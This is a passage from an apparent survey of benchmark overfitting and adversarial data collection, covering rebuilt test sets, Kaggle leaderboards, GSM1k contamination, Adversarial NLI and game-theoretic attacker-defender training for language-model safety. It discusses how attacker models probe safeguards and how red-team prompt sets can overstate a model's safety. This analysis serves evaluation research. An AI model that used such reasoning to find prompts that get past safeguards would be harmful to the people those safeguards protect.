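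The bound can fail if annotators never think of a certain kind of item. Suppose ε is 1% and such items make up 0.5% of the target data. All three classifiers can get every one of them wrong and still keep their error within ε. The vote then errs on at least 0.5% of the target data, more than four times the 0.11% bound. Further rounds make this harder to fix, because each new batch dilutes the starting data, the only place where these items occur. After nine rounds of collection, if the starting data and each batch have equal shares, the items make up 0.05% of the mixture, so getting them all wrong adds only 0.05 percentage points to a classifier's error on it.

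The guarantee also applies to the vote, but developers usually release only their latest model. Classifier 3 may be wrong on up to 3ε of the ordinary data and classifier 10 on up to 10ε, so in theory the latest model could do worse on ordinary data than the first. Giving recent rounds more weight, an option Kiela and colleagues suggested, would loosen the guarantee further.

None of these results addresses whether a benchmark score reflects a model's true performance. Shirali and colleagues deliberately ignore finite samples, so in their analysis no model can score well by chance. Their proof is therefore not evidence about whether refreshing a benchmark prevents adaptive overfitting.

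### The link to boosting

Boosting is a machine learning method that does reach zero error in theory. It combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Each new classifier focuses on the items that the earlier ones got wrong, and the final answer is a weighted vote of all the classifiers.

Boosting, unlike adversarial rounds, increases an item's weight each time a classifier misses it. In the worst case above, the shared item keeps its tiny share of every batch, however often classifiers miss it. In boosting with an error rate of 1%, an item that the latest classifier missed becomes 99 times heavier relative to one it got right. After two misses in a row, it is about 9,800 times heavier relative to an item both classifiers got right, so later classifiers soon have to get it right to keep their weighted error low.

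Shirali and colleagues describe a version for dynamic benchmarks in which the model retains what it learns by growing more complex each round, while fresh examples from annotators prevent overfitting. Its error after t updates is at most exp(−(1−2ε)²t/2). With ε at 1%, this bound falls after 24 updates below 0.00125%, the error at which ordinary adversarial rounds can stall forever.

The paper nevertheless considers this method impractical. To weight each item correctly, the organizers would have to calculate a sum over every possible item, such as every English sentence anyone might write. They would also have to draw items at random from the target data, which may be impossible. A second version avoids the sum by asking annotators for items on which the combined model is wrong or insufficiently confident. Its error bound after t rounds is proportional to the number of possible items divided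 by t². With a billion possible items, and ignoring constants, the bound would be uninformative for about the first 30,000 rounds.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, apply the same comparison to AI agents that repeatedly revise their own code. They observe that such agents overwrite each draft, whereas boosting keeps every attempt and combines them by vote. They also tested whether a vote would help, using a pool of 30 agent runs. A majority vote is right on every task only if fewer than half the voters fail each one. On 23 of the 55 coding tasks, more than half the runs failed, and every round had at least one task that all 30 failed.

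This is a company preprint drafted with AI assistance. Its 30 runs used two models from one vendor with slightly different instructions, and the agents did not train on each other's failures, so it is only indirect evidence about adversarial rounds. It does suggest that shared mistakes, which the worst-case proof depends on, are common among closely related models.

### Attackers and defenders as players

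Theorists don't seem to have extended Shirali and colleagues' model directly. Recent work on safety instead treats adversarial testing as a game between an attacker who writes prompts and a defender model that answers them.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) presents a theorem about a zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender. A reward function scores each of the defender's answers, and the defender tries to raise the score while the attacker tries to lower it. If the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, the defender's answer to every possible prompt scores at least zero, which the paper counts as safe.

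The defender can always refuse, and the paper assumes that a plain refusal scores zero, so the defender's average score at equilibrium cannot be below zero. If some prompt produced a negative score, the attacker would switch to it and push the average below zero. That contradicts the equilibrium, so no such prompt exists.

This guarantee resembles the perfect case in Shirali and colleagues' model, where three classifiers were enough. Both results depend on training that reaches its goal exactly, and the game theorem assumes that the players converge without proving it. Suppose training stops when each player could still gain 0.01 by changing strategy. The same reasoning then guarantees only that the average score on any prompt is at least −0.02, though this extension is not a published theorem. If a harmful answer scores −1 and any other answer scores 0, some prompt could produce a harmful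 answer 2% of the time. An attacker who sent it 100 times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

*MAGIC* (2026) raises the related objection that the 2025 theorem guarantees safety only on average. For example, a defender that gives a harmful answer scoring −1 one time in ten, and a good answer scoring 0.2 the other nine times, still has a positive average of 0.08. *MAGIC* models a game in which the players move in turn, and claims the stronger guarantee that every answer the defender might give at equilibrium is safe.

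*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) changes the order of play to reflect an attacker's advantage. At every stage of the conversation, the defender moves first, and the attacker sees that move before choosing the best response. This is a more realistic picture of an adaptive attacker, who designs an attack against the particular defense in place. A defender who plays optimally is prepared for the attacker's best reply within the game.

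These results are all limited in practice by which prompts the attacker can produce. The proof for the zero-sum game assumes that the attacker would switch to any harmful prompt that works. If the attacker is a language model that never writes in a certain language or style, the two players can reach a stable state where neither gains by changing strategy, even though prompts of that kind still get harmful answers. This gap has the same effect as the annotators' blind spot in Shirali and colleagues' model, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover it.

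## Studies that rebuilt old test sets

Researchers can check whether reuse and leaks have inflated a test's scores by building a second test with the same procedure and running the same models on both. Nobody could have tuned those models to the new items, because the items did not exist yet. If the two tests are equally hard, any drop in score beyond sampling error is inflation. Most of the disagreement about these studies is over whether the tests are equally hard.

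Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divide the drop in accuracy from the old test to the rebuilt one into three parts. The adaptivity gap is the amount by which a model's score on the old items exceeds its accuracy on the whole population they came from. It covers everything from mild tuning to training on the test. The distribution gap appears when the new items come from a slightly harder or easier population. The rest is sampling error, which shrinks as the new test grows. Comparing the two scores gives only the sum of the three.

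### New photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets before large language models, when researchers had been tuning image classifiers on both for almost a decade. For CIFAR-10, they took new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind the original dataset, and two team members did the labeling that students had done originally. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals, and crowd workers followed the original instructions to pick out the ones that showed the right object. The new test sets contained 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 ImageNet images.

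Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Sampling error on 10,000 images is only about one point, too small to explain the ImageNet drop. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. For ImageNet, the figure was about 1.1. If years of tuning had steadily inflated the old scores, the newest models would have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

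Recht and colleagues show how harder images could produce a slope above one. In their simple model, a classifier's accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where s is its skill, μ is the average difficulty of the images, σ is the spread of that difficulty and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier moves the same horizontal distance down the normal curve. Accuracy then falls less near 100%, where the curve is flat, than in the middle. The last column of the table below gives this distance, calculated from the published accuracies.

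| Benchmark | Model | Old images | New images | Drop in points | Distance on the normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
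| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, the drop in accuracy points varies fourfold across models but the distance barely changes, so the newest models show no sign of having overfitted more than the oldest. On ImageNet, the distance is slightly larger for newer models. This could reflect some extra tuning, but the difference amounts to only one or two points of accuracy.

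### Were the new images harder?

Recht and colleagues also tested the difficulty explanation directly. For each candidate photograph, they recorded the selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agreed that it showed the object in question. They then built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same candidates. The version designed to match the original images' selection frequencies, which produced the results above, lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on average. A version that accepted only images with a frequency of at least 0.7 lowered it by 3.2 points, and a version made of the most frequently selected images raised it by 2.1 points.

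All three test sets contained correctly labeled photographs, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them, about as much as the spread between nearly all the neural networks in the study. Benchmark makers can therefore change scores as much as years of research do by choosing different valid images.

But this doesn't fully explain the headline drop. The matched images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the originals, so by this measure they were no harder. Noise in the workers' judgments may be one reason for the remaining drop. Only about ten workers judged each candidate, so some unclear photographs will have received high marks by luck. A raw pool from Flickr probably contains more of these than a set already filtered once, so the new images would be less clear than their marks suggest.

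Recht and colleagues concede another gap in the argument. If overfitting had inflated every model's original score by about the same amount, the ranking and the slope would look much as they do. To rule this out, researchers would need a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first, and the team knew of none for either benchmark.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions routinely produce such pairs. The platform divides a competition's test items into a public part, used for the live leaderboard, and a private part, whose scores stay hidden until the competition ends. Contestants submit predictions for all the items without knowing which part each belongs to. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In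 most of them the split was random, so a difference in difficulty between the two parts could not explain a gap in scores.

The competitions showed very little overfitting. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within two points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. Five competitions had larger gaps. One of them had a non-random split, and the other four had very small test sets or data from only seven people. Among the top 10% of submissions, which should be the most heavily tuned, the gap in the largest competitions was at most about one point.

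One speech recognition contest drew 24,263 submissions, and the public part of its test set had only 3,171 items. The top submissions did slightly better on the private part than on the public part, even though in the worst case described earlier, that many submissions could produce almost any public score.

A more sensitive statistical test did find more small gaps than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions. Roelofs and colleagues therefore conclude that some overfitting may have occurred, but too little to affect which submissions ranked near the top. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, the writers say they were "deeply surprised" by these findings and the ImageNet results.

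Contestants can still overfit if they set out to. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. The survey also left out forecasting contests such as M5 Forecasting, which *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) calls a classic case of a drastic shift between the public and private leaderboards. A large shift in ranks is weak evidence of overfitting, though, because contestants with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance.

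Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protecting a test against adaptive overfitting, and many language-model benchmarks have far fewer. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of ARC Prize, an abstract-puzzle contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

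Small private test sets are also poor at detecting overfitting. *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a leaderboard for ranking search results, rechecked the entries on private queries. The entry ranked first on the public queries dropped to fifth or sixth on the private ones when judges labeled the private results thoroughly. But with only 45 private queries, compared with 5,793 public ones, the drop could easily be noise.

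### A second set of school mathematics problems

The reassuring results from Kaggle may not apply to language models, because developers may unknowingly train on the test answers, which Kaggle contestants never see. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by rebuilding GSM8K as a new set of 1,205 problems, GSM1k.

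Annotators at the data company Scale AI saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps to solve, then wrote an original problem with the same number of steps without using a language model. Other annotators solved each problem independently, and the team discarded any problem whose answers differed. The team then removed problems until the distribution of answer sizes matched GSM8K's. Scale AI paid annotators about $180,000, or roughly $150 for each problem it kept. It published only 50 of the problems at first, to keep the rest out of training data.

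Zhang and colleagues checked whether the new problems matched the old ones. When 19 annotators tried to pick the one new problem out of a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, though this check is weak because one of them, GPT-2, solved less than 1% of either.

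The human checks have limits too. The timed test had only 14 people, so it could easily miss a modest difference in difficulty. Human performance may also be a poor measure of how hard images are for models. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones, even on those that were hardest for models.

An early preprint of *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reported a maximum drop of 13 points and named Microsoft's Phi models and the French developer Mistral's models as systematically overfitted. The revised version lowers the maximum to 8 points but still names both families. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* repeated the 13-point figure in 2026.

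In the revised results, 52 of 63 models scored lower on the new problems, many by less than sampling error. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little sign of overfitting, and Mistral Large was the only Mistral model to show none. The gaps between old and new scores also changed with the prompt. The main prompt included five worked examples from GSM8K's training set, while an alternative used examples from elsewhere and a different answer format.

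| Model | GSM8K score, main prompt | Drop on GSM1k, main prompt | Drop on GSM1k, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

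A negative number means that the model did better on the new problems. Each drop has a standard error of roughly one to two points, so a single gap of three or four points is weak evidence of overfitting. For a few models, the drop also depends on the prompt more than it should, but the drops for Math-Shepherd and Yi-6B-Chat are large under both prompts. Zhang and colleagues rely mainly on patterns that recur across the sizes and releases of a model family.

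### Difficulty, reuse or leakage

The drops on GSM1k are smaller than those on the new ImageNet images, but they are better evidence of overfitting. Harder images lowered every classifier's score by a similar amount. On GSM1k, the scores of models that had done similarly well on the old test moved in different directions. Math-Shepherd fell from 82.6% to 75.4%, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 80.2% to 82.4%. If GSM1k were simply harder, both scores would have fallen.

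If anything, the new problems seem slightly easier, so the measured drops may understate the inflation. Errors in the old answer key could be part of the reason. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites an error rate of 5% for GSM8K. If GSM1k has fewer errors in its answer key, a model that never saw either set should do slightly better on GSM1k, so equal scores could hide a little inflation.

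Test reuse is probably a minor cause, since it had little effect on Kaggle, where it was the main way to overfit. However, GSM8K's test set is small, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have used GSM8K scores to choose which version of a model to release.

Some direct evidence supports leakage as an explanation for the drops. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test problems, assuming that a model assigns higher probability to text it has seen in training. Models that assigned the text higher probability tended to show larger drops, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.36 and several models don't fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd has one of the largest drops but assigned the problems a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training, which rewarded correct reasoning steps on synthetic data,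 passed on GSM8K's solutions without the problems. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, even though their published training data included a few GSM8K problems.

Leakage may be hard to detect in strong models. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a random 10% of the old problems. If it can solve 50% of problems unaided, memorization raises its old score to 55%, a gap of five points. If it can solve 93% unaided, memorization raises the score only to 93.7%, a gap too small to detect with about 1,200 problems. GPT-4o's equal scores on both sets therefore show that it can do school mathematics, but they are very weak evidence of whether GSM8K was in its training data. Zhang and colleagues lean toward a similar explanation, since it seems unlikely that Mistral took care to keep the test out of the training data for its largest model alone.

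A matched rebuild also does not detect overfitting to the style of a test. If a developer trains a model on thousands of synthetic word problems that resemble GSM8K, its scores on GSM8K and GSM1k will probably rise together. The gap between them will stay near zero even if the model remains poor at school mathematics in any other format.

A safety test could go through the same procedure. Suppose a model refuses 99% of the harmful requests on a public list but only 90% of new requests that other people wrote following the same instructions. If comparable models refuse both sets about equally often, its developer probably trained it on the list or on close copies of it. But the same limitation would apply, because the new requests would use only the kinds of disguise that the instructions called for, and so would miss whatever the old list missed.

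## Experiments with people writing questions to fool a model

Real annotators, unlike those in the proofs, find only some of a model's errors, so researchers have run experiments to see how useful the annotators' questions are. Training on the questions is useful if models then improve on other material, and testing on them is useful if the scores rank models correctly. A set of questions may work well for one purpose and badly for the other.

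### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* applies this procedure to natural language inference, the same task as SNLI but with longer passages. A crowd worker receives a passage and one of three labels (follows, contradicts or neither), and writes a statement that fits the label. The model then labels the statement, and the worker immediately sees the probability the model assigned to each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If the model is wrong, the worker explains what probably misled it.

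Two other people then check every statement that fooled the model, and a third breaks ties. The organizers discard a statement if the checkers and the writer still disagree. The round's test set contains only statements confirmed to have fooled the model, while its training set also includes statements that the model got right. The organizers then train a new model on all the data so far for the next round.

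In round 1, writers tried to fool BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In rounds 2 and 3, they tried to fool RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same type. The organizers trained several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. The passages came from Wikipedia, and round 3 added news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to guides.

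| Round | Target | Attempts that fooled it, after checking | Average attempts per passage | Target's score on the round's test | RoBERTa's score after training on all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 0.0% | 73.8% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 8.1% | 6.4 | 19.3% | 48.9% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | 8.6% (6.9% on Wikipedia passages) | 6.4 (7.4) | 20.4% | 44.4% |

Random guessing would score 33%. The target models score below that because each model's test consists of questions it got wrong, so the fooling rate is a better measure of progress. That rate more than halved after round 1, but the organizers had also switched to a stronger model and allowed more attempts. The best comparison is between rounds 2 and 3 on Wikipedia passages, where the rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9%. Another round of adversarial training data therefore seems to have made RoBERTa somewhat harder to fool.

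Training on a round's examples greatly improved scores on that round's test, and little of the gain carried over to the next round. RoBERTa rose from 19.3% to 44.3% on round 2's test after training on round 2's data, but then scored 20.4% on the items people wrote to fool it in round 3. Although nobody targeted BERT after round 1, training it on the data from rounds 1 and 2 raised its score on round 3's test only from 28.8% to 33.4%, which is chance level. Adding round 3's own data raised it to 46.1%.

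The way items were selected explains some of what looks like overfitting to each round's weaknesses. Round 3's test contains only statements that fooled a model already trained on rounds 1 and 2. It leaves out statements the model had learned to handle from those rounds, so it can't measure how much the earlier training helped.

Scores in the forties on these tests are also hard to interpret. RoBERTa scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3 when trained and tested on the statements alone, and only about two points higher when it also had the passages. The later tests were so difficult for the models of the day that the scores barely reflected whether a model had used the passage.

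### How much the choice of target matters

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used the same procedure to collect questions written to fool three models of increasing strength. The task was reading comprehension in the style of SQuAD, where the answer to a question is a stretch of words in a passage. Workers fooled BiDAF, an older and weaker system, 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% of the time and RoBERTa 44.0% of the time. They produced 10,000 training questions, 1,000 validation questions and 1,000 test questions for each model.

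Some of the questions fooled a model only because of the random starting point of its training. When the team retrained BERT on the same data from a different starting point, it answered 19.7% of the validation questions exactly right, although the original BERT had answered none of them correctly. The figure was 15.7% for RoBERTa and 10.7% for BiDAF. Most of the questions remained hard for the retrained models, so the writers had mainly found weaknesses shared by models of the same type.

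The table shows RoBERTa's results after training on 10,000 questions of each kind. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Trained on questions written | Ordinary test (SQuAD) | Test against BiDAF | Test against BERT | Test against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
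| Against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

RoBERTa was tested on questions written to fool it. It did almost as well after training on questions written to fool BiDAF, a weaker model, as after training on questions written to fool RoBERTa. Adversarial training data can therefore stay useful after the model it was written to fool is obsolete. But RoBERTa did worse on ordinary questions when its training questions had been written to fool stronger models. This drop disappeared when the researchers added the full set of ordinary SQuAD questions to the training data.

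The questions also became harder for people, but much less so than for RoBERTa. A typical non-expert scored 78.5 on the test written to fool BiDAF and 73.7 on the test written to fool RoBERTa. RoBERTa, trained only on ordinary questions, fell from 53.8 to 22.1 between the two tests. Ambiguous questions can therefore explain only a small part of the difficulty.

### A randomized comparison

People who choose to write adversarial questions may differ from people who write ordinary ones. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed this problem in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning workers to fool BERT, to fool another model, ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. All groups used the same pool of 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and workers wrote five questions per passage. They earned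 $0.75 per passage, and those in the adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for every question that fooled the model. The study involved 984 workers, 741 of whom wrote questions. It took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

The team then built three training sets from the passages on which at least one question had fooled BERT. For each passage, the first set received the questions that had fooled BERT, the second received the same number drawn at random from all five questions written to fool it, and the third received the same number from the ordinary writers. Each set had about 11,300 questions. The team did the same for ELECTRA, with about 14,600 questions per set, and trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set.

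They tested these models on the three sets that Bartolo and colleagues had collected, and on 12 existing question-answering data sets covering material such as news, trivia, biomedical texts and school textbooks. The table gives the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that matched exactly, for the data from the BERT experiment. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on adversarial writers' questions, random choice | Trained only on questions that fooled BERT |
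|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, against RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial, against BERT | 20.0 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| DROP | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Natural Questions | 47.9 | 48.1 | 41.6 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| SearchQA | 24.9 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Average of all 12 existing data sets | 43.9 | 42.6 | 38.0 |

Training on adversarial data raised scores on adversarial tests but usually lowered them on the 12 other data sets. The main exception was DROP, whose makers had also collected it adversarially. The losses were larger for BERT itself, which scored significantly higher with ordinary training data on nine of the 12, and more than ten points higher on six of those. On the biomedical set BioASQ, BERT scored 35.1% after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it.

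Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. The averages support this for the benefits, since training on all the adversarial questions helped about as much on the adversarial tests as training on only those that fooled BERT. The harm came mostly from keeping only the questions that fooled the model, as adversarial benchmarks usually do. Writing adversarially lowered RoBERTa's score by 1.3 points on average across the 12 data sets, and discarding the questions that BERT had answered correctly lowered it by another 4.6.

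The types of question may explain why. Among 1,130 validation questions, the ordinary writers wrote 148 that began with "when" and 220 that began with "who". The set of questions that fooled BERT had 50 and 159. BERT was probably good at questions about dates and names, so writers who wanted the bonus learned to avoid them, and many of those still written were removed because BERT answered them correctly.

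### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, but adversarial data might need more rounds to help. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* tested this with 20 rounds, using a smaller task to make them affordable. Workers wrote statements about ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday, and a model only had to decide whether each statement followed from its paragraph.

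Three groups, each with just over 100 workers, wrote 11,000 statements per group in 20 rounds of 550. The first group worked without a model. The second tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout. The third tried to fool one that the team retrained after each round on everything the group had written so far. Workers could join only one group, and all three groups worked at the same time of day. Writers fooled the fixed model at a roughly constant rate, but fooled the updated model less often as the rounds went on.

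Eight researchers wrote the test without a model present. Three team members wrote 680 of the 1,000 items, and five outside specialists wrote the rest. The team removed 21 items on which crowd workers too often chose a different label. People scored 93.2% on the remaining items.

For the first four rounds, training on the ordinary statements gave the best results. By round 20, the model trained on updated-target data scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies a score of about 79% for the latter. The model trained on fixed-target data scored in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. The gain was smaller for ALBERT, which had not been a target. It scored 85.8% with updated-target data and 83.1% with ordinary data, or about 16% fewer errors. Adversarial statements cost about twice as much each because workers needed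 longer to write and check them.

The test may have favored adversarial training data, because the experts organized it loosely around categories from an earlier analysis of adversarial examples. The experiment also collected each kind of data only once, so a few unusually inventive workers could have affected the result. The significance tests account for random variation in the test items but not in who wrote the training data.

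### Why the two results differ

The 20-round experiment tested whether adversarial data becomes more useful than ordinary data after enough rounds. Ordinary data led early on, which fits Kaushik and colleagues' result, but adversarial data beat it in the end. This was true even for the group whose target model stayed fixed, which was in effect doing one very long round. Updating the model helped further, but it can't be the whole reason adversarial data overtook ordinary data.

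No single experiment varied these factors, so what follows is inferred from the studies' designs. Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions per passage, whereas the 20-round experiment had about 700 statements. With that many statements per passage, ordinary writers probably start to repeat themselves, while writers who must beat a model have to look for something new. The adversarial statements did contain more distinct word pairs and more complex sentences.

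The training data also differed. The 20-round experiment kept every statement with an agreed label, including those that failed to fool the model, so its data resemble the randomly chosen adversarial questions in the table above, which did little harm on average. Its models had also already been trained on large ordinary collections, including SNLI. In the question-answering experiments, adding ordinary data reduced or removed the harm.

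The choice of test probably matters most. Kaushik and colleagues tested mainly on data from other sources, whereas the 20-round experiment's expert test concerned the same ten paragraphs as the training data. On two outside test sets, all the models in the 20-round experiment did about equally well, including the model from before the experiment. One of these sets was HANS, which checks whether models rely on shallow word overlap. Both experiments show that adversarial training data helps on items close to those in the training data, but neither shows that it improves ability in general. If people refresh a benchmark by the same adversarial method, scores on the next round can therefore rise without much improvement outside the benchmark.

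Some of the disagreement could also come from the difference between the two tasks, inference and question answering. Telling these explanations apart would require many rounds on thousands of passages, with tests on both familiar and unfamiliar material.

### Adversarial items as a yardstick

Data that is excellent for training may still make a poor test. Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting items on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark.

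Their main objection is about coverage. A good test of reading comprehension should cover every skill the task requires, but adversarial collection tends to remove the skills that the target model already has. The missing "when" questions in Kaushik and colleagues' data are an example. If a later model became worse at dates, a test with few such questions would hardly show it. The target model's low score would make the test look demanding even though it had become narrower.

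They also object to the incentive this creates. As in the earlier example of the product reviews, a new model can beat the target just by making different errors. A developer could therefore raise a model's score without improving the model, by training it on text that the target never saw so that the two models' weaknesses overlap less.

The published scores show signs of this bias. *Adversarial NLI* trained RoBERTa and XLNet, two models of the same generation, on identical data. RoBERTa scored higher on the ordinary MNLI test (91.0% to 89.6%) and on round 1, which was written to fool BERT (73.8% to 67.6%). XLNet scored higher on rounds 2 and 3, which were written to fool RoBERTa, by 1.8 and 3.9 points. Each round's test has only 1,000 to 1,200 items, so the 1.8-point gap could be chance. In Bartolo and colleagues' experiment, after training on all the data, BERT did slightly better than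 RoBERTa on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa, and RoBERTa did better on those that had fooled BERT.

The same bias would affect safety tests. If a red team collects prompts that got past one model's safeguards, a newer model will probably refuse more of them even if it is no safer overall, because nobody has looked for prompts that work on the newer one.

### Filtering existing items with a model

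Benchmark makers can also select hard items without asking people to write them. In adversarial filtering, they take an existing pool of items and remove those a model answers easily. HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, is a well-known example. Text-generating models wrote its wrong answers, and other models filtered out the easy items.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied a general filtering algorithm called AFLite. It uses a model that has had a little training on the task to represent each item as a list of numbers. It trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data, has them predict the labels of other items from these numbers, and removes the items that most of them get right. It repeats this until few items are left to remove. The remaining items are hard for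 classifiers that use that model's representation.

Filtering is easier to repeat with many models than having people write questions. Phang and colleagues filtered four data sets, two for inference and two for common-sense questions, with each of 18 models, and then tested separately trained versions of all 18 on each filtered set. Filtering with stronger models generally lowered the scores of all but the weakest models. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the strongest model had filtered the set, none scored above 45%, with chance at 33%.

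The ranking of the models, however, depended on which one had done the filtering. On the two inference sets, filtering with a strong model left nearly all the models scoring between about 35% and 45%, so a few items could change the order. On the common-sense sets, the ranking stayed closer to the original. Models also did disproportionately badly on sets filtered by a model of their own kind. Apart from the very weakest, which had no room to fall, models typically dropped several places out of 18 on such sets, and none rose.

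Filtering also favored items that labelers had disagreed on. Each item in the two inference sets originally had five labels, and at least three had to agree for it to be accepted. The stronger the filter, the less the labelers had agreed on the surviving items. Some of these items may be difficult, and others ambiguous or mislabeled. The pattern resembles the build-up of coin-flip labels in Shirali and colleagues' theory. A model marked wrong on an item with a doubtful label may have given a reasonable answer.

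Phang and colleagues are more cautious about questions that people write. They could examine only two of the models that writers tried to fool, BERT and RoBERTa. They found that RoBERTa scored well below chance on rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, where most other models scored near chance. But the writers' questions were harder for every model, and the strongest models still did relatively well.

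### Replies and repairs

Some of the objections have partial answers. Human checking reduces the problem of doubtful labels. An expert who examined 500 validation examples from each round of *Adversarial NLI* found quality problems in only 3% to 4%. Where people disagree about the right label, Phang and colleagues suggest asking models to predict the distribution of annotators' labels. That requires many more labels per item, but it stops a disputed majority label from deciding which model ranks first.

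Using several target models should reduce the unfairness to any one of them. However, Rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI used several copies of RoBERTa, and RoBERTa still scored far below chance because the copies shared their weaknesses. A mixture of different model types would probably work better. It would not restore coverage of skills that all the targets have mastered, and Phang and colleagues expect that it would not fix the oversampling of disputed items either.

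Test makers can restore coverage by combining adversarial rounds with a static set, as Kiela and colleagues proposed for Dynabench. Kaushik and colleagues suggest having writers edit existing questions until the model fails, which would keep the mix of subjects closer to the original. Test makers could also keep a random sample of everything that adversarial writers produce, though the writers would still have steered away from the model's strengths.

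The strongest argument for hard items is that improvements take far more items to detect when accuracy is near 100%. According to Bowman and Dahl, a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They nonetheless want static tests that represent the whole task, with larger and harder sets. They estimate that 500,000 inference items with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million even under optimistic assumptions. Adversarial selection saves money by leaving out the easy items, but the resulting test no longer covers the whole task.

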